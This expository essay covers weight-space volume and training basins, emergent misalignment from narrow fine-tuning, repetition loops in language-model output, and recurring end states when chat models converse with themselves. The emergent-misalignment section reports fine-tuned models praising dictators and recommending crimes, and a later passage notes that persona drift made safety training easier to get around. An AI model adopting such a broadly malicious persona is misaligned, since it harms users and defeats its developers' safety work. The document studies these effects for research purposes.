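For a large network, random guessing would never find the right region. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start at the trained weights and work outwards. In its basic form, their method has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Find how far the weights can move in that direction before the network's outputs change by more than a set amount.
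3. Raise this distance to the power n, where n is the number of weights.
4. Average the results over many directions, and multiply by a constant that depends only on n.

The longest directions dominate the average. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A random sample almost certainly misses the longest directions, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the optimizer already stores. They also replace volume with the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall in the region, because the volume can be infinite if some weights have no effect.

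For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true value is probably higher, since the method still tends to underestimate it by an unknown amount.

They also trained an image classifier with a penalty for doing well on a set of held-back images. This "poisoned" network fitted its training data but generalized badly. Its region ended up smaller than a normally trained network's, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although it was larger for much of the training and became smaller only after about 30,000 steps. However, Juneja and colleagues point out that training reaches such extreme solutions only when someone deliberately rewards bad generalization. Among their normally trained copies of BERT, the sharpness of a minimum poorly predicted how well the copy generalized.

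### A region's volume and its basin

One low-loss region can have a smaller volume than another but a larger basin of attraction. Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 10. Its loss is low from 1 to 1.5 and from 7 to 9, and peaks between these regions at 6. Guessing weights at random until the loss is low would end in the second region 80% of the time, because it is four times as wide. But training moves downhill, so it reaches the first region from every start below 6. If starts are spread evenly, 60% of runs end there.

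That 60% is the first region's basin stability, where the stated distribution is that of the starting weights. Mingard and colleagues measured the equivalent for each set of answers when they trained their networks, and they describe it as a measure of the size of a basin of attraction. They also measured volume by random sampling. The two quantities agreed closely in their networks, which leaves open whether they agree elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose estimate only volume, and suggest measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour as future work.

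Unlike the volume, the basin depends on the optimizer. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that networks trained with SGD tend to rely on simpler features, while those trained with Adam, another common optimizer, learn a richer set. Adam also did better on six benchmark datasets that contained misleading features. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial data the optimizer can determine which function a network learns even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimizers to produce solutions with the properties they want, instead of judging optimizers only by speed.

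### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Language models can also learn more than their training data require. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this broad change emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course.

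A model trained on insecure code could fit it by learning to write bad code without changing otherwise, or by becoming malicious in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found the second, broader solution much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps its loss low when the weights are disturbed. Stability is therefore related to the volume around a solution, while efficiency has more to do with its distance from the starting weights, which affects whether training reaches it.

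Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the training schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, and raised and lowered the training step size in various patterns, which might move a run from one minimum to another. No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. The runs may all have ended in one region, or in several regions with the same problem. The test covered only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may exist that these schedules could not reach.

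Models trained on different harmful datasets also reach similar solutions. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that their weights changed in similar directions, and that mixtures of two such models behaved much like the originals.

Nadaf traces the broad solution to a few directions in the model's internal activity that were present before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical answers, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences lay largely along the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced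 misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This suggests that narrow training has broad effects because it changes something the model uses for every subject. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a narrow solution was available.

Nadaf also found that the original model's loss curved about seven times as much in the direction of the broad solution as along comparable random directions. This counts against one simple explanation based on volume, that the broad solution is easy to reach because the loss is flat in its direction. But Nadaf measured the curvature around the original model, so the region around the misaligned model could still be large.

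It is also unclear how stable the misaligned state is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths equalized, repeated training could move the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and treats the cause of the broad effect as unresolved. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' objection that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that experimenters should mix in harmless data.

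### What volume implies about a network's goal

Suppose CoinRun agents that run right occupy a thousand times as much weight space as agents that seek the coin. If the sizes of the basins roughly follow these volumes, training will probably produce an agent that runs right. But if it produces a coin-seeker anyway, the larger volume is no reason to say that this agent's real goal is to run right. Its weights determine what it does, and the other networks that training could have produced have no effect on it. As with the two identical memories whose engineers stored different patterns, once a network's present state is known, facts about its origin add nothing to an explanation of its behaviour.

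Volume can still help to estimate the goal of a trained network that nobody has tested properly, but a few tests outweigh even a strong expectation based on it. Suppose 95% of training runs produce agents that run right, and the rest produce coin-seekers. If someone has watched a new agent only on the original levels, where both goals lead to the same place, the best estimate is still 95% that it runs right. Suppose also that when the coin is moved, a coin-seeker collects it 90% of the time and an agent that runs right collects it 20% of the time, by accident. If the agent collects the coin in one such level, the probability that it is a coin-seeker rises from 5% to 19%. After three successes in three independent levels it is 83%, and after five in five it is 99%.

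Inspecting a network can sometimes replace testing it. Li and colleagues looked at which brackets a network attended to in familiar strings, and could usually predict from this which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones. The attention patterns that predicted a rule did not always help the network apply it, and some interfered with it.

Tests and inspection can only distinguish between goals that someone has thought to compare. An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that moving right was the better description. When nobody has made the comparison, the best estimate still comes from what training usually produces.

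## Repetition loops in generated text

A language model writing a long text responds mostly to its own earlier output, whereas the CoinRun agents moved through a game that existed apart from them. Sometimes the model's output settles into repeating a single sentence.

### Writing as a dynamical system

A language model takes a text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The state of this system is the text so far, its starting point is the prompt, and its rule is the model together with the method of picking tokens.

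The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable next token, so each text has exactly one successor. The whole text never repeats because it grows at every step, but a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If the oldest tokens drop out as new ones arrive, only the tokens in the window affect what comes next, so they can serve as the state. A loop is then a cycle of states in which the window returns to the same tokens after some number of steps, and the same continuation follows.

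*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that greedy decoding with a limited window must end in such a cycle. The proof is the earlier argument about a system with finitely many states. It explains little about real loops, which often repeat after one sentence, because even a short window has so many possible states that the text could run almost indefinitely before repeating.

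Most programs pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, while a temperature of 0.2 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the method becomes greedy decoding.

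*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that text sampled in this way from a limited window is a Markov chain, meaning that the present state determines the probability of each next state. If every state can eventually lead to every other, no loop can last forever. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) adds that, for simpler models with a short fixed window, the share of time spent in each state normally approaches a value that doesn't depend on the starting state. Strictly speaking, such a system has no separate basins, and a loop is only a group of states where it stays for a long time.

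With a very short context window, researchers can sample the basins directly. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) ran 17 models from 96 random token pairs each, giving them only the last two tokens as context and always choosing the most probable next token. In eight models, at least 30% of the starts ended at a token that then repeated forever, and most of these ended at the same token.

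For the Pythia models, that token was the line break. In the largest GPT-Neo model, 59% of the starts also led to the line break, but fewer than 4% settled on any token. Both families trained on the same text, so the training text alone does not determine whether a common destination is also a trap. But these traps may have little to do with ordinary loops, since they vanished in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens.

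### Why repetition feeds on itself

Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetitive machine-written text in 2020. *DharmaOCR* (2026) recounts that they showed a phrase becoming more probable each time it occurred.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then showed it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, each repeated 100 times. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off, even for the random strings.

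Probability rose fastest for sentences that were already likely, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. The model did not learn this from many examples of repetition, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training articles repeated the previous one.

The finding also counts against an earlier theory by Fu and colleagues, in which each word depends only on the one before it. If that were true, a sentence would be no more probable after ten repetitions than after one.

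The usual explanation involves attention heads, parts of a transformer that pass on information from earlier tokens. Some of these, called induction heads, copy earlier text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes how an induction head attends to "oranges" and makes it more probable as the next token if the current token is "love" and the text earlier contained "love oranges". This helps a model repeat a name correctly or continue a pattern. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear abruptly early in training, and that disabling them removes most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Loops may be a side effect of this copying, since each repetition gives the heads another match to copy.

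*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second kind of loop, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. This kind appears very early in training and does not need a dedicated copying circuit.

### The chance of escape

Suppose a text has started to repeat a sentence, and every round has the same 1/2 chance of ending the loop. The probability that the text is still looping after n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, so the loop is certain to end eventually, and it takes two rounds on average.

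Self-reinforcement makes escape less likely with every round. Suppose the chance halves each time, to 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The text then stays in the loop with probability 1/2 in the first round, 3/4 in the second and 7/8 in the third, so

P(never escapes) = 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

| Rounds | Still looping if the chance of escape stays at 1/2 | Still looping if it halves each round |
|---|---|---|
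| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.289 |

Nearly all the escapes happen early. A text that is still looping after five rounds has a 97% chance of looping forever.

A loop can trap the text permanently only if the chance of escape falls fast enough that the chances over all rounds add up to a finite total. Chances that halve each round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and with those chances the probability that the text is still looping after n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero.

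In a real model with a limited context window, the chance of escaping a loop eventually stops falling. Once the window contains only the loop, every repetition starts from the same state and has the same chance of being the last. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000 and the repeated sentence has 20 tokens, escaping will take another 200,000 tokens on average, which is more than many programs allow.

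Some sampling methods can make a repetition loop impossible to leave, even though they are meant to choose tokens at random. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, often 0.95, and discards the rest. If the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.96, it is the only one left to choose. When every token in the loop meets the threshold in this way, the model can only keep repeating the loop.

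### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several such models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers (51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones), although the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%.

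To find out why, the team trained small transformers to walk through a map. The path from the start led to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. In the training examples, each step went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. The right branch was hard to learn. A model that cannot tell the branches apart splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each branch 0.14, so going back becomes the most probable move. Under greedy decoding, the trained models mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and reached the goal about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

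A second cause appeared even when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version, the training walks picked branches at random until they found the goal. The model should have given every branch an equal chance, but it made small errors and tended to repeat them. On 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, it ranked the same branch first, so it kept going down the same few branches. It succeeded 44% of the time under greedy decoding and about 99% of the time with some randomness. When the training walks slightly favoured untried branches, the loops disappeared.

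The experiments also produced both cases of the escape calculation. In one setup, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant as a loop continued. When the team replaced one in a thousand training examples with a walk that looped throughout, that probability instead rose towards 1. A few repetitive documents in a language model's training data might have the same effect.

Raising the temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct the model's learning errors. In one version of the map task, at a temperature of 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

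Loops can begin before any words repeat. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) found that models often restated the same idea in different words for some time before repeating themselves exactly. A detector that tracked the models' internal activity predicted 64–76% of these loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens ahead, but also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal answers. Many texts therefore seem to be in or near the loop's basin well before a reader would notice.

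Duan and colleagues also compared models from 2025 or earlier on 700 difficult problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15–62% of them, and models tested through a company's servers looped on 5–23%. On AIME problems, with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, none of the open reasoning models looped more than 10% of the time.

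### Training against loops

Developers can now remove most exact repetition. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that a small reasoning model looped on 15.7% of test prompts midway through training and on 15.0% after learning from worked examples. Further training that marked looping answers as bad reduced this to 4.3%, and a penalty for repetition during reinforcement learning helped reduce it to 0.4%.

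In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described a narrower method, which finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that point. The method cut looping from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Larger models have the problem too. *Jais 3*, a report from November 2026, describes the same kind of training for six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

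A model that stops looping may still not reach an answer. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Liquid AI's method to Qwen3.5-4B and tested the resulting model on 400 prompts in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* The original model looped on 181 of the prompts, and the new one looped on none. But on 113 of those 181 prompts, the new model ran out of space before it finished.

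The same team studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to loop when they write long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Switching off three neurons left four loops among 128 test runs, and different runs got stuck on different constellations, as one would expect of a system with several attractors. Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all the loops in those runs, but in 96 new runs it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, so the neuron is evidently not a general switch for looping. In the larger models, such edits often replaced exact repetition with endless self-correction, probably because no edit could supply a fact the model lacked.

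### Loops over whole texts

A loop can also form when a program feeds a model's finished output back as its next input, so that the state is a whole text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each round paraphrasing the previous output. The models tended to alternate between two wordings of a sentence, even though many others were possible. In one example, a model called the filibuster a "safeguard to prevent" something in rounds 7 and 9, and a "protection to stop" it in round 8.

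Each model's score measured how closely every paraphrase matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning a perfect two-step cycle. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, so the cycles were approximate. A score of about 0.32 would mean texts two rounds apart were no more alike than a text and its direct paraphrase.

The cycle persisted under moderate disturbances. On longer passages, changing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words. Switching between four models did not break the cycle either, so it does not depend on any one model's quirks.

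The task partly explains the cycle. Each paraphrase has to keep the meaning of the current text and change its wording, and the text before that one already does both. When the team asked for a text that differed from the previous two, the cycle grew to three steps. They normally took the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases, and the cycle weakened when they chose one of the ten at random.

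Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau built a loop from two different kinds of model. As PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) describes, Stable Diffusion XL turned a short prompt into a picture, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. Their abstract reports 700 runs of 100 rounds at seven levels of randomness. However unusual the first prompt, the runs ended in one of about 12 common motifs, such as a stormy lighthouse or a palatial interior. (Two chat models answering each other make a similar loop out of conversation.)

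These motifs are probably not attractors in the strict sense. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the researchers continued some runs for up to 1,000 rounds. The pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds, but some runs switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. A noisy system with several metastable states switches between them in the same way.

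### Is a loop a goal?

Loops do fairly well on the old tests for having a goal, because the paraphrase cycle persists through small edits and Gemma's loops still occur when the prompt is reworded. But nobody trained a model to write "Volans" 41 times. One view is that a loop is a malfunction, and another is that it shows what the model's dynamics favour, regardless of what its developers wanted.

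There is a good argument that OpenThinker3-1.5B is malfunctioning when it loops. It was trained to imitate a larger model that loops less often. A perfect imitator would loop just as rarely, so the extra looping must come from errors in what it learned. In the case of the two identical memories, training history could supply a standard for judging an outcome but could not explain it. Here the errors are also in the network, which assigns too little probability to useful steps, and they help explain why it loops. When Pipis and colleagues had the larger model continue one of the smaller model's texts from just before the final loop, it made progress, so that text was in the loop's basin only for the smaller model.

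The argument is weaker for a model trained only to predict text. Anyone who has read the same sentence 20 times on a page should expect to read it again, so a model that predicts another repetition may be predicting well. The trouble comes from the program that uses each prediction as the next piece of writing, which can produce useless text even when every prediction is reasonable.

The dynamics do favour the loop, but they include the method of picking tokens. With the same weights, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops often at a temperature of zero and rarely at high temperatures. If the favoured end state were the model's goal, raising the temperature would change its goal. A defender could reply, without contradiction, that the goal belongs to the model and the picking method together, but the goal would then be a poor guide to what the model would do under other settings.

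In the list of constellations, the entries were stuck on "Volans", but the numbering continued correctly to 88, the number of constellations there are. One part of the behaviour still seems to have followed the task while another part had fallen into a loop. The view that the model had acquired the goal of repeating "Volans" doesn't explain why it counted to 88, and if it had simply broken down, the count should have gone wrong too.

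The image motifs fit the second view better, because the exchange has no correct final picture. Hintze attributes them largely to what people photograph, and therefore to what the models saw in training. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, recount a related proof by Griffiths and Kalish. It shows that if each learner learns from the previous one's output and follows Bayes' rule, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' initial assumptions rather than the original data. The image and text models did not learn between rounds, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but repetition could bring out their biases in a similar way. A bias is still much less than a goal, just as the faults that repeated photocopying brings out are not the photocopier's goal.

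## Recurring end states in conversations between language models

Two copies of a chat model can form a loop much like the one between the picture and caption models. In this setup, which researchers call self-play, a program passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had written it, until the program ends the exchange.

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. The copies had no task, only an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had emerged without intentional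 training.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Spiral emoji, which fill the most striking transcript, appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, and a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in the set.

The state also appeared in safety tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. But when Anthropic allowed the two copies to end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after exchanging thanks and before using any spiritual language.

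### Different endings for different models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests that came out in April, compares several generations of Claude. The researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using different wordings of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, mostly about its own experience. The endings differed too:

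| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exchanges of single emoji | about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the card, estimates the figure for Haiku 4.5 from a chart. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

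Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) have no section on self-play.

Anthropic reported that the bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but a later experiment found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. A judge model assigned each stretch of conversation to one of six phases, and the last two, spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression", counted as bliss. Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

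The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's researchers counted long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji separately from exchanges of single emoji, while "symbolic compression" could cover both. The instructions also differed. The six phases came from earlier work on the bliss state, so they can be used to measure how far a conversation has moved towards that state but not whether it has settled into another.

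In February 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, looked for other end states. They gave each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five opening lines that invited free conversation, then let two copies of it talk for 30 turns. Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way whichever line opened them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drew up procedures and kept refining them. Grok produced grand phrases with little connection between them. Claude Opus 4.5 discussed its own honesty, said goodbye and then exchanged empty messages with its copy.

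The Opus 4.5 result is less certain than the others. A commenter on the study, wyatt_walls, noticed that the copies seemed to know from the start that they were two AI systems, and suspected that the researchers had used a different system prompt for those runs. In another Opus 4.5 conversation, the model declared the conversation finished and claimed to be its facilitator. The same commenter doubted that this was an attractor.

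### Changing the prompt and the training

The MATS team also tried to steer GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending. When they asked for a conversation about climbing, it began with ordinary advice, moved on to scripts for settling arguments about how gyms grade routes, and ended with the two copies repeating "Grades are local" to each other. In another run, the system prompt forbade frameworks, protocols, version numbers and decision trees. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the model was again offering a branching set of choices.

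Combining the ban with the topic worked better. In three runs, the copies kept talking about climbing until the end of the conversation, but they analysed each slip of a foot as a chain of causes, the way the model usually analyses procedures. The habit partly persisted under both changes, though its most recognizable form disappeared.

To find out where such endings come from, the team ran the same experiment on OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training. The first stage after basic training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Copies from early in this stage repeated lists of safety policies, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. By step 6,000, every conversation had become an exact loop of polite offers to help. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, ended these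 loops, and the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories instead.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The first versions from this stage discussed physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations consisted of brief, meditative messages about waiting and being present. This is evidence that training can create or remove an ending, because the model's basic design stayed the same. But five conversations per version are too few to say which part of the training was responsible. The finished OLMo models produced a mixture of meditation, long farewells and ordinary discussion, with no single characteristic ending.

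### Measuring the pull between two models

Descriptions such as "meditative" depend on the reader. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared replies numerically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Another program converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for replies with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic so that debates on different topics could be compared.

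In self-play, the models began close together and moved apart as the debates went on. To measure how separate their end points were, Ko and Geiping calculated

separation of A = (average squared distance from A's end points to those of the nearest other model) ÷ (average squared distance of A's end points from their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula can't give a score below 1. It divides by A's own spread, and the numerator always equals that spread plus the other model's spread plus the squared distance between their centres. Suppose two models both end at 0 in one debate and at 2 in another. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between their end points is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, so the score is 2 even though their end points are identical. Four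 of the eight models scored below 2.

The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that each model has its own region. The plotted paths are better evidence. So are the findings that the models still moved apart when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant, and that repeated runs of the same debate ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. Their measure of contraction compares how far apart two models end when they debate each other with how far apart they end in self-play:

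contraction = 1 − (distance between end points when paired) ÷ (distance between end points in self-play)

Across 17 pairings, the models ended an average of 23.6% closer together than in self-play. The contraction was largest for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, at 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% farther apart. Some contraction would probably occur even if neither model affected the other's style, because two replies in the same conversation are more likely to cover the same details than replies from separate conversations.

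Another measure, the pull on a model, is 0 if the model ends at its own self-play end point and 1 if it moves all the way to its partner's. Only movement along the line between these two points counts. The pull averaged 0.266 for Claude Haiku, the most resistant model, and 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily moved.

Chance can produce some of this pull. Suppose a model usually ends at (0, 0) and its partner at (1, 0), but the model's self-play run used for comparison happened to end at (0, 0.5). If the model debates its partner and ends at (0, 0) as usual, the measured pull is 0.2, although the partner had no effect on it. Averaging several runs would reduce this error.

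The wording of the replies supports the claim that Haiku influences its partners. A judge model scored each reply for how much it commented on the conversation itself. Haiku had by far the highest score in self-play, and models paired with Haiku commented on the conversation more than they did when paired with copies of themselves. The MATS team saw a similar exchange of habits when Claude Sonnet talked to Grok. The two invented a colour called "synchroil" and swore vows to it. Sonnet then warned that they seemed to be stuck in a pattern and suggested ending the conversation. Grok agreed, and they gradually fell nearly silent.

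### Are these endings attractors?

Groups of similar end points are not enough to show an attractor, because something must also draw nearby conversations towards them.

In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) found such groups in DeepSeek-V3. Bricknell gave the model 1,000 long conversations from a public collection and, at the end of each, asked it to "feel into" whichever part of the conversation was most alive and express this in words or sounds. Four methods of sorting the answers each produced five clusters. The content of a conversation predicted its cluster moderately well, with an agreement score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

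A commenter objected that the question might have produced the clusters, and suggested asking something plainer, such as what word comes to mind. If the clusters then disappeared, they would reflect the question rather than the model. The subject matter clearly had an effect, since about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic and one cluster was "sensual". A more basic problem is that the model answered only once per conversation. It never continued from an answer outside a cluster, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether such answers lead into one.

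Vasilenko (2026) makes the same distinction in *Identity as Attractor*, for a different experiment in which reworded versions of a document describing an AI agent's identity produced similar internal activity in two language models. Vasilenko claims only that the activity forms a cluster, and leaves open whether anything draws it there.

The self-play studies follow conversations over time, and many starting points lead to similar endings. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described trying to steer Claude towards the dark prophecies that other people had obtained from it. He got almost none, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. This is good evidence of plasticity in Nagel's sense. Bowman added that a prompt can prevent the bliss state by steering the conversation elsewhere, so the state's basin of attraction does not include every starting point.

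There is much less evidence of persistence. None of these studies reports interrupting a conversation after it had settled and checking whether it returned to the same end state. The paraphrasing experiment, which altered some words after every round, came closer to a proper test than any of the conversations. GPT-5.2 returned to procedures despite a ban, which shows that a habit can withstand a changed instruction, but the ban was in place from the start and so did not interrupt a settled conversation. Pairing a model with a different partner is also a steady push, like the constant h in the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³, and should move the end point for as long as it lasts.

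To test directly whether the bliss state resists disturbance, a researcher could take a conversation that had reached it, insert a request to plan a train journey, and let the copies continue for another 30 turns. A second pair would start with the same request and no earlier conversation. The state would count as resistant if the first pair returned to spiritual language far more often than the second pair reached it. Repeating the test with most of the old transcript deleted would show whether the return depended on copying earlier words.

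Thirty turns may also be too few to show where a conversation settles. Bowman said that very long runs go from mania to calm and then to many empty turns, with perhaps a single candle emoji. In that case the bliss state is a stage on the way to near silence, and whether it is counted as the end state depends partly on how many turns the conversation is allowed to run.

Most models seem to have several end states. If 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations end in circular talk about ending, two random conversations will end in different categories at least 49% of the time. The finished OLMo models ended differently depending on the opening. In the experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, the six models that took the surveys reached the spiritual phases in 21 of 30 conversations. The four models that usually reached these phases produced only 20 of the 30 conversations, so Grok 4.3 or GPT-4.1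 nano must have reached them at least once, although both usually ended elsewhere.

These counts depend on the categories. Someone who grouped emoji, empty messages and repeated goodbyes together as "nothing left to say" would find fewer end states than Anthropic did. The opening alone does not determine which end state a conversation reaches, because two conversations with the same opening can diverge after a few randomly picked words.

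### Drift and the influence of earlier text

Training gives a chat model a default character, usually a helpful assistant. The model can gradually move away from this character during a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. As Ko and Geiping recount, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In 2026 Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, the Assistant Axis, that indicates how close a model is to its default character. Models drifted furthest from that character in conversations about themselves or with vulnerable users. Vasilenko adds that pushing a model's activity along this axis changed how stable the character was and how easily users could get around the model's safety training.

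Drift shows that the transcript affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change lasts after the conversation returns to ordinary subjects. That could be tested with a sweep in which the questions become gradually more personal and then gradually less so.

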